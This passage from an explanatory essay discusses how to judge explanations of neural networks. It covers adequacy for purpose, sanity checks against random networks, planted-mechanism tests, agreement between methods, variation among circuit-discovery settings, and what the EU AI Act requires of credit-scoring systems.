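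Durán does not think accuracy alone makes an algorithm reliable. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, with an AUROC of 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, but AUROC measures ranking, not accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had not just memorised the photographs. But this check can't rule out a shortcut, because any consistent difference between the two sets of photographs would produce the same result.

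Durán argues that this network does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not connected to any accepted account of them. So besides an algorithm's technical performance, Durán considers whether experts have built sound scientific concepts into it and whether its results survive debate and replication.

Durán's version of reliabilism thus already requires evidence from outside the network. It also concerns belief in predictions, which Oh and Jin agree a good record can justify. They deny only that such a record justifies a claim about mechanism. Durán's own example of Ptolemy supports them, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

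### What a network can reveal about associations

Scientists can also look for something less than a mechanism. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses data on Portuguese school pupils, graded from 0 to 20. In a simple linear model, the predicted mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network using all the available information about the pupils cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights do not correspond to anything in a school.

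The network as a whole does correspond to something. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for each combination of inputs, so h(x) ≈ E[Y | X = x], where Y is the mathematics grade and X is everything known about the pupil. If we average h over pupils whose Portuguese grade is p, we get

E[h(X) | Portuguese = p] ≈ E[Y | Portuguese = p]

This is the average mathematics grade of pupils with that grade in Portuguese, which is a fact about pupils as well as the network. We have to average over realistic pupils. If we changed only the Portuguese grade, the network would be making predictions for pupils who may not exist.

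This is a good answer to the view that explanations tell us only about the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues stress that the result is only an association. It doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would improve a pupil's mathematics, since hard-working pupils may do well in both. The result also doesn't affect Oh and Jin's argument, because they don't count predictive regularities as structure.

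### From a hypothesis to a finding

The most modest reply is that explanations of networks only suggest hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept this, provided the hypothesis fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can at least be tested on the phenomenon itself. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take a similar view of circuits and other mechanisms found inside networks. They recommend testing such hypotheses with experiments, new datasets or measurements that are independent of the network analysis and, where possible, of the network itself.

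The right test depends on how much the hypothesis claims. In the diabetes study, measuring tissue samples was enough to show that islets lie closer to fat cells in people with the disease. The researchers also suggested that chemical signals from nearby fat cells affect how the islets work. The distances can't confirm this, because the disease might instead change the tissue around the islets. A direct test would be to expose healthy islets to those signals and measure whether they release less insulin.

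## What checks justify relying on a model of a model?

Whether a decision tree is a good model of the bank's network depends on what someone wants to do with it. A tree that imitates the network may be good enough for a teller who wants to warn applicants of a likely refusal, but useless to an engineer who wants to delete one of the network's rules.

### Good enough for what?

Philosophers call this standard *adequacy for purpose*. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it there are very likely to achieve that purpose. The context includes the users, their method and their circumstances. Parker prefers judging adequacy to "confirming" a model as a whole, because scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, and success in one job can lead them to trust it in another where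 those assumptions do harm.

On this view, accuracy is not always enough. A complete list of the network's weights, for example, doesn't help an applicant. An inaccurate model can still predict well if its errors are small or if large errors cancel out, so a good overall result is weak evidence about the parts. Some purposes also restrict the method, for example by requiring a model to predict an event for roughly the right reasons. A tree that uses postal district where the network uses income could predict refusals well enough in the bank's region, but not for the right reasons.

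The most direct test is to try the model in a sample of the uses that matter, but this is sometimes impossible. For example, engineers need to know whether their simulation of drifting radioactive material works before a nuclear accident happens, so they test it on other materials in other places and then judge how much the differences matter.

The evidence often doesn't settle whether a model is adequate for a purpose. In that case, Parker suggests considering a less demanding purpose. For example, a circuit diagram that nobody can trust as an explanation may still be adequate for suggesting experiments. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that judging adequacy by purpose can work badly when one group produces data and another uses them. Wallis writes about microbiome research, but explanation software involves a similar split. The developers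 of LIME can't know what every bank will use it for, so the bank has to do much of the checking.

### Predictions on new inputs

The simplest check is to compare the meta-model's predictions with the target model's behaviour on inputs not used to build the meta-model. Fidelity scores and assessor calibration are both checks of this kind. If the inputs are a random sample of those the user will meet, the check directly tests whether the meta-model is adequate for predicting behaviour. It can reveal that a meta-model has only memorised its examples, but it can't distinguish between two accounts of the target model that make the same predictions on the sample.

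*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the program chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, researchers can't tell whether the neuron detects men or doctors. Detecting doctors would suggest bias. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing a sentence about a male nurse, but not by using more text from the same source.

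Such shifted inputs often cause trouble in practice. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature linked to refusing requests, identified from chats, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Testers can only try the shifts they think of, but the intended use helps them choose. A bank that plans to lend in a new region should test its tree on applicants from that region, and can worry less about applicants it will never have.

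### Changing the target model

Interventions can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If the engineer changes an applicant's district and leaves income alone, the engineer can tell from the score whether the network uses district or income. Researchers apply the same reasoning inside a network when they switch off neurons or replace their values.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to say in advance what changing a feature should do and what result would count as failure. Many proposed features do badly by this standard. Changing one often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and changing quite different features can have the same effect. Koh and colleagues had more success with a network designed to estimate named medical signs before making its final prediction. When experts corrected those estimates for knee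 X-rays, the predictions improved. But the experts had to choose the signs beforehand, and signs chosen for one task don't transfer easily to others.

A successful intervention shows that a part matters under the conditions tested, but more than one account of that part may fit. Méloux et al. and Sutter et al. found rival accounts that all passed such tests. An intervention can also fail on a part that matters, because another part may take over.

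### Would a random network give the same explanation?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. As a similar control for networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it still yields an explanation.

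Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this control well known. They tested methods that produce saliency maps, and they did it in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

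Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test of random weights, because their maps changed substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left, so such maps can't help anyone debug a network. Some of them looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any network.

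Judging this check by eye is unreliable. Suppose a method multiplies each gradient by the input, and the image is a white digit on a black background, with black stored as 0. The product is 0 across the background whatever the weights are, so the map still shows the digit's outline even if the gradients are pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of this type still looked right after randomisation, although their pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

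Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weak evidence for it, because a method that coloured each pixel according to an arbitrarily chosen weight would also pass. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the result also varies with the distribution of the images and that researchers shouldn't rely on the check alone to compare methods.

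Random networks can also give results well above zero without any flaw in the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained a probe to detect whether film reviews were positive from the activity of a language model with random weights, and the probe did better than guessing. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activity still depended on the words in the review, which gave the probe something to detect. The check should therefore measure how far the trained network's result exceeds those of the random networks. This comparison can take little compute. If the trained network beats 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

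Later versions of the check have cast doubt on sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often got similar scores for readability and reconstruction whether the language model was trained or random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions they randomly set and then froze each feature's direction, and in another they did the same to what activates the feature. The rest of the autoencoder learned as usual.

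| Test of the autoencoder | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying because editing is an intervention. Partly random features did as well as trained ones, so the 0.72 alone does not show that training found the features the model uses. However, one of the baselines let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

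### Planting a mechanism and looking for it

Researchers rarely know the true mechanism of a network, but they can build a test case where they do. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they already knew. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity. They made up 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated the activity by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

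When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activity but found almost none of the planted features; one of them found three out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

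The feature frequencies help explain why a good score can accompany such a poor result. In the second setting, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the activity while missing most of the features. This would be a serious problem for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Testing on a planted mechanism can show that a method fails, or that a score doesn't measure what people thought it did. Success on such a test is weaker evidence that the method works on real networks, where features may be related to one another and may not be directions at all. A method that fails the test might still work on a real network, since a test with 3,200 unrelated features in 100 dimensions could be harder than the real problem.

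### When methods agree

If several methods give the same explanation, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of ten features correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. But if they always make the same errors, they are still right only 60% of the time when they agree. LIME and SHAP are mathematically related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

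Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore propose two criteria:

- **Explanation method robustness.** Each method, taken alone, should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases.
- **Explanatory robustness.** Different methods with the same goal should give similar explanations for the same case, and should not also agree when the cases differ.

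A researcher would check each method before asking whether the methods agree. The requirement that different cases get different explanations is the useful addition, because without it a method that always gave the same answer would look perfectly robust. Guided BackProp violates this requirement by producing the same map for a trained network and a random one. The strict requirement is too strong, since the bank may refuse two very different applicants for the same reason. Schuster and Boge allow for this with a weaker version, in which different cases only have to be unlikely to get similar explanations.

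They also acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria is evidence against an explanation, but nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet the criteria are right. Testing explanations on models with planted mechanisms would be a good way to measure this.

### Two analysts, one network

Even analysts who use the same software have to choose settings, and published work supports many different choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter for circuits. The study used GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run and varied seven things:

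- the score that guides the search for a circuit
- the way of switching parts off
- the altered prompts used for this
- the measure of whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour
- the strictness of that measure's threshold
- the form of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Excluding one of the seven search scores, which crashed on the software's own standard task, left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a short statement, like those companies might file with regulators, giving the part of the network most involved and how widely the circuit was spread.

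Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is widely distributed, came from 41.1% of combinations. The next most common, that it depends mainly on late layers and is concentrated in a few parts, came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

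Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Requiring the same measure of success reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. It was still 27.1% under the strictest control, which compared circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, leaving only whether the layers were early, middle or late.

The largest circuits partly account for that last figure. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, probably because a circuit that big includes most of the network's components. Without these circuits, Mahale's figures imply that two circuits of equal size lead to different statements about 45% of the time.

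However, the discovered circuits were not arbitrary. At equal size, statements based on them differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, or about 45% and 70% without the largest sizes. If size is ignored, the discovered circuits have the higher rate, at 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random ones. Mahale explains that large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable.

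The circuits are not interchangeable. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right, and they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015). But the smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right only about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would probably not report a circuit that can't do the task. These circuits may have got through because over half of the surviving combinations used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, not how well the circuit works alone. The 73.2% therefore probably overstates how much two careful analysts would disagree.

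The study also covers only one old, small model and one task. Mahale planned a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. Larger models have more parts to disagree about, but nobody knows whether they would produce more disagreement or less.

Mahale suggests that a company should file such a statement only if a large share of defensible settings, such as 80%, 90% or 95%, lead to it. A regulator then wouldn't have to decide which settings are right. But companies could raise the share by listing only convenient settings. A stable statement can also be wrong, so stability alone doesn't justify trusting Guided BackProp's maps, which are very stable.

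### What the EU AI Act requires

These checks will soon matter in EU law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", assess the technical measures that help users interpret outputs, and include test reports and the system's accuracy for specific groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027. Private companies' systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

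The current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives applicants a separate right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and the postponement doesn't mention Article 86. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so it is unclear whether applicants can use the right before then.

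Mahale goes further than the text in calling mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the documentation. The text doesn't mention circuits. It lists "general logic" among the design specifications, next to what the system is designed to optimise, so a provider could arguably describe that logic without analysing any neurons. Much of the rest concerns behaviour, which tests on new inputs can address. Mahale's result matters if a provider does file a circuit as evidence of how its system decides. An authority that repeated the analysis with other published settings might get a contradictory answer, and neither side could show from the circuit alone which answer was right.

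Applicants need a different kind of explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, even a true statement about early layers is inadequate, and so is the bank's letter that mentions only debt. A letter that gave both reasons would be adequate.

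### Matching claims to checks

The engineer, the regulator and the applicant rely on different kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example from the bank | Checks it needs | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will behave so | "The network will refuse nearly everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income." | Predictions on new inputs from the intended use, and on the shifts the user expects; calibration if the claim gives a probability | How the network reaches its decisions, and what it does with inputs unlike those tested |
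| It works so | "These neurons work out whether debts exceed 40% of income." | Interventions with results predicted in advance; comparison with randomised networks; recovery of planted mechanisms by the same method; agreement across methods and reasonable settings | Whether an account that nobody has tried would fit equally well |
| Changing this will change that | "Switching off these neurons will remove the debt rule and leave the other rule intact." | The change itself, made on a copy of the network; comparison with random changes of the same size; tests for side effects on new and shifted inputs | Why the change works, and whether it will still work after retraining |
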